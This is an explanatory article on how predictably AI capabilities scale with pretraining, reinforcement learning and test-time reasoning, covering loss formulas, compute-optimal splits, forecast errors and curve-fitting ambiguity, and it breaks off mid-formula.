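# How predictably AI capabilities scale with pretraining, reinforcement learning and test-time reasoning, and what that allows developers to plan

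## What does it mean for a model's capabilities to scale predictably?

Large language models tend to improve as developers use more computation, and the improvement often follows a regular curve. A formula for that curve, fitted to the results of several training runs, is called a scaling law. Despite the name, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) describes these laws as empirical observations with no inviolable principle behind them. Developers still rely on them because the largest training runs cost too much to repeat. They train a series of small models, fit a curve to the results, and use it to decide how to build the large one.

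Meta released Muse Spark, the first model in a new family, in April 2026. *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) states the company's aim that its model's capabilities "should scale predictably and efficiently", and reports results along three axes: pretraining, reinforcement learning and test-time reasoning.

### Meta's claims for Muse Spark

Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text. The result is called the base model. Meta spent nine months rebuilding its pretraining recipe, including the architecture, optimiser and data selection. To measure the improvement, it fitted a scaling law to a series of small models and compared how much compute, counted in arithmetic operations (FLOP), each recipe needs to reach the same performance. The new recipe needed less than a tenth of the compute of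 Llama 4 Maverick, Meta's previous model. On a plot of performance against compute, this saving is the horizontal gap between the two recipes' curves. For example, if the old recipe reaches a given performance level with 10^24 FLOP and the new one with 10^23, the saving is tenfold. It stays tenfold at higher levels only if the curves remain the same distance apart on a logarithmic compute axis.

In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks, and training adjusts it towards the attempts that earn reward. Meta acknowledged that large-scale RL is notoriously unstable but reported "smooth, predictable gains" from its own system. On the training problems, the share solved in one attempt and the share solved at least once in sixteen attempts both grew log-linearly, meaning that each doubling of the number of RL steps raised each share by a fixed amount. Accuracy also rose smoothly on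 a set of tasks that the model had not seen in training.

Test-time reasoning is the compute a model uses while answering. During RL, Meta rewarded correct answers but penalized thinking time. On some tests, such as the mathematics competition AIME, this produced what Meta calls a phase transition, in which the model first improved by thinking longer, then reasoned in far fewer tokens, then thought longer again and improved further. For hard problems, Meta also runs several agents in parallel, which it found worked better than having a single agent think for longer, at a comparable waiting time. The resulting "Contemplating" mode scored 58% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, and 38% on FrontierScience Research.

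All of this may well be right, but it is hard to use as a forecast. The post's text contains no fitted formula or compute figure, and Meta did not compare any prediction with a later result, so we can't judge the forecast error. *Life After Llama*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, lists the parameter count, architecture, training data and training methods among the details Meta did not disclose. The RL axis also counts steps rather than FLOP, and a step uses more compute when the model writes longer answers. If answer lengths shrink and grow during training as Meta describes, a line that is straight when plotted against steps may not be straight when plotted against compute.

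Developers generally agree on the division between pretraining, RL and test-time reasoning. Microsoft AI (2026), describing its model MAI-Thinking-1, wrote that the early training stages give the base model broad knowledge but leave open how it should behave, carry out long tasks or allocate computation while answering. RL teaches those things. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, writes that test-time compute includes repeated attempts, longer reasoning, search over partial solutions and checking candidate answers. A developer pays for pretraining and RL once per model, but pays for reasoning every time somebody asks a question.

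### What goes on the vertical axis

"Capability" is not something anyone measures directly, and the choice of stand-in matters a good deal.

Pretraining loss is the average error in predicting the next token of held-out text, so lower is better. Suppose a model gave probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to the three tokens that actually came next. The loss on each token is the negative natural logarithm of its probability, which gives 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08, for an average of 1.39. A model that gave each token a probability of 1/4 would have the same loss. Pretraining loss is also called cross-entropy loss or log-perplexity, and is measured in nats.

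A downstream score measures performance on an actual task, such as 65% for 130 right answers out of 200. On a multiple-choice test with four options, a model that knows nothing scores about 25% by guessing, so a series of small models can stay near 25% while their loss falls steadily. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of DeepMind's Gopher models. Every version with fewer than 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) scored under 30% on MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, while the version with 280 billion scored 60%.

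Where a model can try a problem repeatedly, researchers report pass@1, the share of problems solved in one attempt, and pass@k, the share solved in at least one of k attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If p = 0.2 on every problem, pass@1 is 20% and pass@16 is 97%. If the model instead always solves two problems out of ten and never solves the other eight, both are 20%. Meta plotted both metrics because pass@1 alone doesn't distinguish these cases. RL can raise pass@1 merely by making a model more consistent on problems it could already solve occasionally, and Meta took the parallel rise in pass@16 as a sign that the model had not lost variety in its reasoning. Pass@k overstates a system's performance in one respect, because it counts a right answer among the k attempts even when nobody can tell which one it is. Zhao remarks that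 the formula's result depends almost entirely on assuming independent attempts and perfect selection.

### The shape of the curve

Three curve shapes are common in scaling research. The numbers below are invented to show how each curve changes with every tenfold increase in compute.

| Compute, relative to the first run | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power law: loss above its floor | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.41 |
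| Log-linear: score (%) | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 |
| Sigmoid with a ceiling of 60: score (%) | 0.6 | 5.5 | 30 | 54.5 | 59.4 |

In the power law, each tenfold increase in compute leaves 80% of the previous value. Starting from 1, the absolute gains shrink (0.20, then 0.16, then 0.13) but never reach zero. The usual formula for pretraining loss adds a power law of this kind to a floor that no amount of compute removes.

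The log-linear row gains ten points per tenfold increase in compute. This looks like steady progress on a chart with a logarithmic compute axis, but going from 20% to 60% took 10,000 times the compute, which launch posts with such charts seldom emphasize. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* argues that the straight lines for OpenAI's o1 model show severe diminishing returns. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, treats the same relation as good news. *Can bigger-is-better 'scaling laws' keep AI improving forever?* quotes him as writing that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it". Whether the relation is encouraging depends on how fast compute gets cheaper and how valuable the next ten points are. The straight line also cannot continue indefinitely, because a percentage score cannot exceed 100.

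A sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that rises slowly, then quickly, then flattens as it nears a ceiling. Studies of RL often fit one to their data. Measurements from the middle of the curve can mislead forecasts because they can fit a straight line equally well. The three central points of the bottom row (5.5, 30 and 54.5) rise by 24.5 points each time. A developer who had measured only those points would forecast 79% for the next run, but the sigmoid gives 59.4%.

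### Four things "predictable" can mean

That example separates two claims that are often both described as "predictable" scaling. The weaker claim is that the curve is smooth in hindsight, meaning that a simple formula passes close to the points once the runs are finished. Meta's RL plots support at least this claim. Even this is useful to establish for RL, since Ganguli and colleagues cite work on Atari games in which changing only the random seed gave markedly different results. Still, the three central points of the sigmoid were also smooth in hindsight.

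A more demanding claim is that the curve extrapolates to larger runs, which can be tested by fitting the formula to smaller runs and comparing its predictions with the results of larger ones. In *Predict before you train* (2026), physicists did this for models of particle collisions, on the principle that a scaling law is only useful if it predicts models outside the fit. They fitted the law to runs of up to 3×10^18 FLOP, then trained five more models with up to 3.4×10^20 FLOP. The law predicted all five losses to within one percent.

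Comparing such tests requires knowing how far each one extrapolated. The extrapolation factor is the compute of the predicted run divided by the largest compute used in the fit. For the physicists it was 113. The same ratio applies within a single run. Someone who fits the first 10,000 GPU-hours of RL and predicts the score at 40,000 is extrapolating by a factor of 4. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a much larger extrapolation, in which OpenAI forecast GPT-4's final loss from models with about 10,000 times less compute. OpenAI made the forecast shortly after the run began, without using any partial results, and reported that the curve predicted the loss "with high accuracy", but did not give a figure for the error.

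Errors usually grow with the extrapolation factor. Suppose the true exponent of a power law is 0.10 but the fit returns 0.11, and the two curves agree at the edge of the measured range. The forecast of the loss above its floor is then 2% too low at a factor of 10 and 7% too low at a factor of 1,000. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) gives the general result that uncertainty about the exponent widens the forecast range with the logarithm of the distance from the pilot runs, and uncertainty about the floor widens it further.

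Delphi is a public series of 88 training runs that share one recipe. *Meta Models* (2026) fitted a forecasting method to 81 of the runs, none above 3×10^20 FLOP, and tested it on the other seven. Its average error in loss was 0.005 nats at 10^21 FLOP and 0.006 at 10^22, about 3 and 33 times the compute of the largest fitted run. At 10^23 FLOP, 333 times that compute, the error was 0.032. The average over all seven runs was 0.0093, which understates the error for anyone planning the largest run, because the other six were much closer to the fitted range. The size of the extrapolation is also a poor guide to the error if the recipe changes as compute grows. According to Zhao, a trend that has held over several orders of magnitude can break because of, among other things, a shortage of good data or a change in context length (how much text the model can take in at once).

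Another claim is that a forecast extrapolates to other tasks. A developer may predict the loss correctly and want to know how well the model will code, or may measure gains on the tasks used in RL and hope for similar gains elsewhere. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) describes improvement with compute as smooth and predictable for loss and "to a lesser extent" for downstream tasks. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) plots scores on tasks the company had targeted after pretraining against scores on tasks it had not, at several levels of reasoning effort. Muse Spark 1.3's scores followed one trend. The newer Muse Wonder Full did better on the untargeted tasks than that trend implied, which Meta credited to its larger base model. A forecast based on the older model's trend would therefore have underestimated the newer model's scores on those tasks.

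Predicting which abilities will appear is hardest of all. Ganguli and colleagues give the example of three-digit addition in GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1% of sums right, the 13-billion version 8%, and the 175-billion version 80%. The small models' results alone gave very little to extrapolate from. Their explanation is that any one task is a tiny part of everything a model predicts, so performance on it can change quickly while the average changes smoothly, much as a day's weather is harder to forecast than a season's. *On the Unexpected Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) discusses the same problem and cautions that the choice of metric may create some of these sharp jumps.

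Besides predicting GPT-4's loss, OpenAI's report forecasts the model's success on HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems, from models trained with about 1,000 times less compute. It sets aside the 15 hardest problems and sorts the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecasts were good for most groups, although GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest. But the method only works for problems that every small model solves at least once, given enough tries. It therefore can't forecast abilities that the small models don't show at all, which are the ones people worry about.

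### What hangs on a forecast

Different decisions need different kinds of predictability. A developer with a fixed compute budget has to choose between training a larger model on less text and a smaller one on more, and a good extrapolation of the loss helps a lot with that choice. It also helps in choosing the recipe (architecture, data, optimiser and settings). OpenAI explained that extensive tuning is not feasible for a run the size of GPT-4, so the settings have to come from smaller runs. For this choice, the forecast can even be somewhat wrong, as long as the recipe that is better at small scale is still better at large scale.

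How long an RL run should be depends on how close performance is to its ceiling. In the invented sigmoid above, going from 100 to 1,000 units of compute adds about 25 points, and going from 1,000 to 10,000 adds five. A developer would like to know which gain to expect from the next tenfold increase.

Hardware is the most expensive item to plan for. Ganguli and colleagues argued in 2022 that scaling laws "de-risk investments" in large models, because a buyer can estimate in advance roughly how much general improvement the money will bring. The small runs needed for these forecasts also take costly compute, as Stanford HAI's *New Approach to Scaling Laws Could Change How AI Models Are Trained* points out. One way to limit the risk is to scale up in stages. Meta calls Muse Spark the first step on a "scaling ladder", a series of models of increasing size. In a companion announcement, Meta described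 the model as small by design, with each generation validating the last before the company builds a larger one. A developer who covers a 10,000-fold increase in four tenfold steps, refitting the curve after each, never has to extrapolate by more than a factor of 10, but has to spend more time and train three intermediate models.

Safety preparation depends on forecasting what a model will be able to do, which is the kind of forecast developers are worst at. A team has to decide which dangerous abilities to test for and what protections to have ready before the model finishes training, and predicting its loss to the second decimal place is of limited help with those decisions. OpenAI said in 2023 that it planned to register predictions for various capabilities before large training runs begin, and that it hoped this would become a common goal in the field.

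## How is pretraining loss forecast from smaller runs?

Developers have a more settled procedure for forecasting pretraining loss than for anything else they try to forecast. They train small models of several sizes with the same recipe, fit a formula to the models' losses on held-out text, and extrapolate it to the compute budget of the large run. They also use the formula to choose the large model's parameter count and number of training tokens.

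*ArchSpace* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a public platform where researchers propose changes to model architecture and test them on a standard ladder of five compute budgets, from 10^18 to 10^20 FLOP. At each budget, the researcher trains models of several sizes, the larger ones on fewer tokens. This set of equal-compute runs is called an IsoFLOP sweep. The size with the lowest loss falls between a tiny model trained on plenty of text and a huge one trained on very little.

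Runs should be compared only after they finish. Training usually ends with a phase in which the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) falls towards zero, and Wang and colleagues found that rankings among unfinished models can reverse during that phase.

Developers also have to choose which held-out text to measure loss on. ArchSpace averages the loss over eleven kinds of text. Microsoft AI used nearly 40 private test sets for MAI-Thinking-1 and gave code half the weight, science and mathematics 17.5% each, general knowledge 10% and other languages 5%. The loss that Microsoft minimized therefore depends on a judgement about what the model is for.

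The ArchSpace option that uses the least compute trains one model at each of five budgets, with settings borrowed from a baseline, for a total of 1.4×10^20 FLOP. The most thorough option trains five model sizes at each budget and tries sixteen combinations of learning rate and batch size (the amount of text the model processes before each adjustment) for each size. That takes 400 runs and about 1.1×10^22 FLOP, or 80 times as much compute.

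### The loss formula

Two equations do most of the work. One gives the compute C of a run with N parameters and D training tokens:

C ≈ 6ND.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, explain the factor of 6. When a model makes a prediction, each parameter is used in about one multiplication and one addition per token, which is 2N operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about another 4N, so the total is about 6N per token. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, counted every operation for models of 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters, and each total was within 10% of the formula's result. For the largest run of the Delphi series, Marin's *About Delphi* lists 25.0 billion parameters, 628 billion tokens and 10^23 FLOP, and the formula gives 9.4×10^22.

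The other equation, from Hoffmann and colleagues, gives the loss:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because the next word of a text is never fully predictable. A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and doubling N multiplies it by 2^−α. B/D^β is likewise the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted all five constants to their runs and got E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. The values depend on the text and the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens), so other developers have to fit their own.

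Leaving out E can make a forecast much too low, even though a plain power law fits nearly as well over a narrow range of small models. Kaplan and colleagues left it out, while noting that the loss would have to flatten out eventually. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) reports that on Pythia, a public family of models, a power law without a floor put the loss of the 12-billion-parameter model 0.50 nats too low, which is a very large error for this kind of work.

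### The best split between parameters and tokens

With C fixed, the product ND is fixed at C/6, and a developer can only trade parameters against tokens. Replacing D with C/(6N) leaves a loss that depends on N alone:

L = E + A·N^−α + B·(6N/C)^β.

The first penalty falls as N grows and the second rises. Setting the derivative to zero gives the lowest point:

α·A/N^α = β·B/D^β.

In words, the split is right when 1% more parameters would reduce the loss by as much as 1% more tokens. If parameters bought more, it would pay to shift some compute towards them. Solving for N and D gives

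N_opt = G·(C/6)^(β/(α+β)) and D_opt = (1/G)·(C/6)^(α/(α+β)), where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)).

Substituting these into the loss formula gives a power law in compute for the loss above the floor, with exponent αβ/(α+β). A developer who keeps to the best split can therefore fit a curve directly to loss against compute, without treating N and D separately.

The published constants give G = 1.34, an exponent of 0.45 for parameters and an exponent of 0.55 for tokens. The calculation below uses two budgets, one 100 times the other.

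| | 10^22 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Best number of parameters, N | 5.2 billion | 41 billion |
| Best number of tokens, D | 323 billion | 4.0 trillion |
| Tokens per parameter | 63 | 98 |
| Penalty for limited size, A/N^α | 0.203 | 0.100 |
| Penalty for limited text, B/D^β | 0.246 | 0.121 |
| Loss, including the floor of 1.69 | 2.14 | 1.91 |

With a hundred times the compute, a developer can train a model eight times larger on about 12.5 times as much text. The loss above the floor roughly halves, from 0.449 to 0.221, but the total loss falls by only 11% because the floor makes up most of it.

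For a fixed compute budget, the loss also changes very little near the best model size. If a developer with 10^22 FLOP trains a model of twice the recommended size on half the text, the loss rises by only 0.01 nats. An optimally sized model could have reached that higher loss with about 14% less compute. Forecasts of the best model size can therefore be off by a factor of two without doing much harm, but forecasts of the loss itself don't have this margin for error.

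### How Kaplan and Chinchilla reached different splits

Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that the best model size grows with training compute C as C^0.73, while the number of training tokens grows only as C^0.27. By this estimate, a developer with ten times the compute should train a model 5.4 times larger on 1.9 times as much text. Developers followed this advice when they trained GPT-3 (175 billion parameters, 300 billion tokens), DeepMind's Gopher (280 billion parameters, 300 billion tokens) and Megatron-Turing NLG (530 billion parameters, slightly under 300 billion tokens).

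Hoffmann and colleagues then trained more than 400 models and estimated the split in three ways. First, they trained models of 70 million to 10 billion parameters for four different lengths each and found the run with the lowest loss at each of 1,500 levels of compute. This "envelope" method gave exponents of 0.50 for both parameters and tokens. Second, they ran IsoFLOP sweeps at nine budgets between 6×10^18 and 3×10^21 FLOP, fitted a parabola to each sweep, and fitted a power law to the parabolas' lowest points, which gave 0.49 for parameters and 0.51 for tokens. Third, they fitted the loss formula to all the final losses, using an error measure that limits the influence of outliers, and got 0.46 and 0.54. All three methods suggest increasing parameters and tokens at about the same rate.

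The large-scale test was a model called Chinchilla. For Gopher's compute budget, nearly 200 times the largest IsoFLOP budget, estimates of the best model size ranged from 40 to 70 billion parameters. The team trained a 70-billion-parameter model on 1.4 trillion tokens, and it beat Gopher on nearly every evaluation, including the MMLU exam, where it scored 67.6% against Gopher's 60.0%. This fits the loss formula, in which Gopher's limited size adds 0.05 nats to its loss and its limited text adds 0.25, so more text could reduce the loss far more than more parameters could. For Chinchilla, the corresponding penalties are 0.08 and 0.16.

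Hoffmann and colleagues attribute most of the difference between their results and Kaplan and colleagues' to the learning rate. A run performs best if its learning rate finishes falling just as training ends. Kaplan and colleagues used one long schedule for every model, so losses measured partway through were higher than those of runs planned to stop there. This made training on less text look less effective than it was, which contributed to their recommendation to grow the model faster than the data. Model size also contributed, because the curve of best loss against compute bends slightly, so extrapolating from small runs gives a different result from extrapolating from large ones. Many of Kaplan's models had fewer than 100 million parameters, while most of Hoffmann's had more than 500 million. Hoffmann and colleagues saw the same bend in their own data and warned that they might still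 be overestimating the best size for large models. However, *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) found that rigorous tuning produces scaling laws that hold even at a few million parameters, though it advises extrapolating them with care.

The mistake wastes compute but raises the loss only slightly. Scaling the table's best 10^22 FLOP model to 100 times the compute with Kaplan's exponents gives a model with 149 billion parameters, trained on 1.1 trillion tokens. Hoffmann's formula gives it a loss of 1.93, compared with 1.91 for the better split between parameters and tokens. A developer using the better split could reach 1.93 with about 60% of the compute, and the model would also be much cheaper to run.

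A popular rule of thumb, repeated in the lecture notes *Scaling Laws*, is that the best split is 20 tokens per parameter. This matches the envelope and IsoFLOP estimates. The table's 63 and 98 come from the constants of the formula fit, which the replication attempt *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) disputes.

Developers now train at ratios far above all of these, because a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to use. Microsoft's base model is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters on each token. It has 34.7 billion of these active parameters and was pretrained on 30 trillion tokens, or about 865 tokens per active parameter. The model in Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) has 23.4 billion active parameters and was trained on 23.8 trillion tokens, a ratio of about 1,000. Microsoft ran most of its architecture tests at 100 to 200 tokens per active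 parameter, so to apply the results to its main run, it had to extrapolate to a higher ratio as well as to more compute.

### Comparing two recipes

Developers often care more about whether a change to the recipe is worth adopting than about the exact loss of the next model. They usually decide using the kind of comparison behind Meta's tenfold saving for Muse Spark, and Microsoft AI has published the calculation it uses.

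Microsoft fits L = A·C^−α + E to a ladder trained with the existing recipe (A and α here describe compute, so their values differ from those above). If a model with a proposed change reaches loss L′ using compute C′, the fitted curve implies that the old recipe would need (A/(L′ − E))^(1/α) FLOP to reach the same loss. Microsoft calls this figure divided by C′ the efficiency gain. A gain of 1.3 means that the old recipe would need 30% more compute.

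Small differences in loss correspond to large differences in compute. With the exponent from the worked example, 0.154, a change that removes 5% of the loss above the floor lowers loss as much as using 1.4 times the compute. A little noise in the loss can therefore make a useless change look like a good one.

The gain stays the same at every scale only if the two recipes have the same floor and the same exponent. Suppose an old and a new recipe reach the same loss at 10^20 FLOP, but the old one has an exponent of 0.154 and the new one 0.160. By 10^24 FLOP, the old recipe would need 1.4 times as much compute to match the new one. If the exponents were swapped, the new recipe would need the extra compute, even though the change looked harmless in the small test. And if one recipe has a lower floor, it eventually reaches losses that the other can't reach with any amount of compute, so the compute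 ratio between them is undefined.

How often this happens seems to depend on what people test. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) measured gains from well-known components such as activation functions, normalization and optimisers by swapping them one at a time. Most gains were below 2x, all of them together came to less than 10x, and only one gain changed with scale. By contrast, Microsoft AI reports that the benefits of new ideas and datasets often shrink as compute grows, and it wants evidence at several scales before it accepts a change. Both findings may be right, because standard components have already survived years of use at large scale, unlike most new ideas.

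Developers also have to choose whether to compare designs by FLOP or by training time. Microsoft tried a design with expert layers throughout the model in place of its own alternating layout. The gain was 1.03 when measured in FLOP, slightly in favour of the change, but 0.82 when measured in training time on Microsoft's hardware, and Microsoft kept its own layout. It still uses FLOP for most comparisons, reasonably, because established designs have had years of speed tuning that new ones lack.

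### Carrying the settings from small models to large ones

A ladder measures a recipe fairly only if every model on it has good training settings, and these change with model size. The learning rate that suits a small model is usually too high for a large one. Developers therefore also fit scaling laws to predict good settings for larger models.

Wang and colleagues swept learning rate and batch size at every rung and fitted power laws to the best values. For their ladder based on the Qwen3.5 architecture, the best learning rate scales as M^−0.408 · D^−0.152, where M is training compute per token (about 6N), and the best batch size scales as M^−0.047 · D^0.485. A model ten times larger, trained on ten times the text, therefore needs 28% of the old learning rate and 2.7 times the old batch size. Because the two settings depend on each other, the learning rate should double if the hardware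 calls for a batch four times the best size.

Their fit includes the loss added by a poorly chosen learning rate. For a model with a billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens, being off by a factor of two adds about 0.005 nats, and being off by a factor of four adds about 0.024. Because small errors add so little, *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization* (2026) counts every combination within 0.2% of the lowest loss as optimal and fits its trend through all of them. But two recipes can differ by only 0.005 nats, so a comparison is close to worthless if only one of them was carefully tuned.

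Marin, the open project behind Delphi, tunes the training settings once on a small reference model and then adjusts them by rule for larger runs. It multiplies the learning rate by (T₀/T)^0.3, where T is the number of training tokens and T₀ is 2.5 billion, and makes other adjustments for size. For Delphi's largest run, this factor alone cuts the learning rate to about a fifth of its reference value. Microsoft instead sets the shape of its models from the number of layers alone, which determines the width, the number of attention heads and the size of the experts. Each model is therefore a scaled copy of the next smaller one.

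These rules mainly give a starting point for choosing settings. Wang and colleagues later trained billion-parameter models on 150 billion tokens, using about nine times the compute of the largest run in their scaling ladder. The best settings differed from the predicted ones, so they had to search again, which isn't an option for a frontier run.

### How far off the published forecasts are

Many of the error figures in ladder papers were measured on runs used for the fit, including the average of about 0.25% for Wang and colleagues' full formula.

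The best public example of a real forecast is Delphi. Marin fitted its formula to runs of up to 3×10^20 FLOP and registered a forecast for a run of 10^23 FLOP before training it. According to Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, the model card of one of the smaller models, the final loss came within 0.2% of the forecast, even though the run used about 300 times the compute of the largest run used in the fit. For a loss of 2 to 2.5 nats, that is an error of at most 0.005 nats, much smaller than the 0.032 nats by which the general-purpose method in *Meta Models* missed at the same scale. Registering the forecast ruled out choosing the formula after seeing the result, but this is only one run.

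Forecast errors look small as a percentage of total loss because most of that loss is the irreducible floor, which is easy to extrapolate once it has been fitted. Expressing the error in compute is fairer. With Hoffmann's constants, a 0.2% error in loss at 10^23 FLOP is equivalent to an error of about 8% in compute. That is accurate enough for planning a large run, but not for choosing between two recipes that differ by 5% in compute. For those choices, developers directly compare series of smaller runs of each recipe and hope that the errors common to both cancel.

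Microsoft AI uses its ladder of models, from 365 million to 35.6 billion active parameters, mainly for such comparisons. It reports efficiency gains estimated from the ladder but no forecast error for the final model.

### What breaks the simple formula

Hoffmann's formula treats the penalties for limited model size and limited training text as independent and adds them. Newer formulas often let them interact by raising their sum to a fitted power. In ArchSpace, this cut the average error at the best settings from 0.48% to 0.13% on one ladder and from 0.62% to 0.11% on the other. Hoffmann's simpler form was least accurate at the smallest and largest budgets, and extrapolation starts from the largest. *Skaling* (2026), from which Wang and colleagues took the idea, tests such formulas on harder cases: held-out models of up to 25 billion parameters, well beyond the fitted runs in both size and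 amount of training text.

Changing the data can throw off a forecast more than a badly chosen formula. A mixture of training text that wins in small models can lose in large ones, though developers often assume the ranking will hold. Microsoft AI tested this with two mixtures, one heavy in code and one heavy in science and mathematics. On held-out science text, the science-heavy mixture won with models of 5 billion active parameters, as expected. With 23 billion active parameters and about 20 trillion tokens, it led early in training but finished behind the code-heavy mixture. Microsoft suspects the cause was two sources of good but repetitive science text, which made up 11.8% of the science-heavy mixture and 0.3% of the other. They probably helped the small model a lot but left the large one with little more to learn from them. Microsoft now checks its leading mixtures at 2.8 times the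 compute of the main search, and in the final round the winner no longer changed.

Any repetition of data violates an assumption of the formula, which treats all D training tokens as new. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted it to runs that made less than one pass through their data. They estimated that a compute-optimal model with a trillion parameters needs 21 trillion tokens. Good text on particular subjects runs out long before that. Microsoft had about 300 billion tokens of good mathematics and used them 5.3 times on average, with a limit of eight repeats for any dataset. When it tests data on its ladder, it shrinks the sources so that the small models repeat them about as often as the large model will. Otherwise, the small models would train only on fresh text, which would make a scarce source look better than it is.

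Formulas that account for repeated data forecast less well. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) fitted one to small models and tested it on larger ones. The typical error was about 8% of the loss, compared with 5% on the fitted runs, which the paper describes as transferring cleanly across a tenfold range of model size. At a loss of 2.14 nats, an 8% error is 0.17 nats, more than the gain from ten times the compute in the worked example. Such a forecast might help a developer decide whether to buy more data, but it can't predict the loss of a particular run with much precision.

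Some of the problems with scarce data come from leaving training settings at their usual values. *Pre-training under infinite compute* kept the text fixed and increased both the number of passes and the size of the model. The models eventually overfitted with the usual settings, but when weight decay (a pull on the parameters towards zero) was made 30 times stronger, the loss again fell as a power law in model size.

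In mixture-of-experts models, it isn't obvious which parameters N should count. The active parameters determine the compute per token, while the total determines how much the model can store. Every model in Microsoft's ladder uses 8 of 512 experts, yet the ratio of total to active parameters rises from 11 in the smallest model to 29 in the largest, in large part because of the vocabulary table, which turns tokens into numbers. The table holds about 205 million of the smallest model's 365 million active parameters but under 4% of the largest model's. Kaplan and colleagues had left such tables out of N because the trends were cleaner without them. Microsoft avoids having to define N by fitting the loss to compute, but the small models still differ in composition from the large model whose loss they are used to predict.

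Mixture-of-experts models also seem to do worse than standard models when text is repeated. In a controlled comparison by Ni and team, ordinary mixture-of-experts models did worse on repeated data than standard models matched on either compute or total parameters. Smaller runs of standard models on fresh text would therefore poorly predict the loss of a mixture-of-experts run that is short of data.

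The loss of mixture-of-experts models can still be forecast. In spring 2026 Marin preregistered a forecast loss of 2.252 for a mixture-of-experts run of 10^23 FLOP, with 129 billion parameters, of which 16 billion were active. The run achieved a lower loss than forecast, which a developer would welcome but which is still a forecasting error (Liang, 2026, *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*).

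## How much does a forecast depend on the way the curve is fitted?

Even with good runs, an analyst fitting a curve has to choose a formula, decide which runs to keep, choose how to measure the curve's error, and search for the constants that minimize it. Many of these choices barely change how well the curve fits the runs but can greatly change the extrapolation, mainly because the data rarely determine the floor and the exponent separately.

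### Why the floor and the exponent are hard to tell apart

Let x be compute relative to the smallest run, and suppose an analyst has runs at x = 1, 10 and 100. Here are two candidate curves:

Curve A: L = 1.7 + 1.0·x^−0.15

Curve B: L = 1.5 + 1.2·x^−0.1167

| x | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curve A | 2.700 | 2.408 | 2.201 | 2.055 | 1.951 | 1.826 |
| Curve B | 2.700 | 2.417 | 2.201 | 2.036 | 1.910 | 1.739 |

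The curves agree to within 0.01 nats at all three measured points because, over a short range, a low floor with a slow decline looks the same as a higher floor with a faster one. At a million times the smallest run's compute, they are 0.087 nats apart. If B is right, the developer can reach A's final loss of 1.826 with a fourteenth of the compute. If A is right, reaching B's final loss would take about 2,300 times the planned compute.

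A little algebra shows where the trouble comes from. When three runs are evenly spaced on a logarithmic compute axis, their losses above the floor shrink by the same factor at each step. So if the losses are y₁, y₂ and y₃, then (y₂ − E)² = (y₁ − E)(y₃ − E), which gives

E = (y₁y₃ − y₂²) / (y₁ + y₃ − 2y₂).

The denominator measures how much the curve bends, and for curve A it is only 0.085. Dividing by such a small number magnifies any error in the losses. A badly chosen learning rate can easily raise the middle loss by 0.009, which is enough to lower the estimated floor by 0.2 and turn curve A into curve B.

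Even many runs can give an unreliable forecast if they are all small. *Small-Scale Experiments* compared scaling laws fitted to independent samples of 128 runs each, with models of 4 to 34 million parameters. The laws agreed near the data, but their estimated floors varied widely. Ranking models by extrapolating such laws far enough therefore amounts to ranking them by their estimated floors. Fixing the floor in advance doesn't solve the problem, because any error in it then shifts the fitted exponent. In *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026), a study of models trained on text and images, lowering the assumed floor reduced every fitted exponent. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) found that leaving the floor out altogether changed the exponent fitted to six Pythia models by nearly a factor of two.

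Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, measured the ambiguity on four real ladders, including those of Chinchilla, Llama 3 and Delphi. They fitted Hoffmann's formula in the usual way, then searched for other constants that fitted the runs at least as well. At 300 times the largest run's compute, the compute needed to reach a given loss differed between the highest and lowest of these curves by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the ladder. Some of that range reflects poor searching, since the usual fits had 2% to 180% more error on the runs than the best possible fit. The range also describes extremes, not typical errors. Marin's registered forecast from Delphi came within 0.2% of the actual loss, even though the Delphi runs alone could not rule out much worse forecasts.

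### How to measure the misfit

The simplest error function adds up the squared differences between predicted and observed losses. If the noise is random and equally large in every run, this is the statistically efficient choice, but one botched run can pull the whole curve towards its result.

Hoffmann and colleagues used a function that limits this pull. It takes the difference z between the logarithms of the predicted and observed losses, which is roughly the relative error, and applies the Huber loss:

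Huber(z) = z²/2 if |z| ≤ δ, and δ(|z| − δ/2) otherwise.

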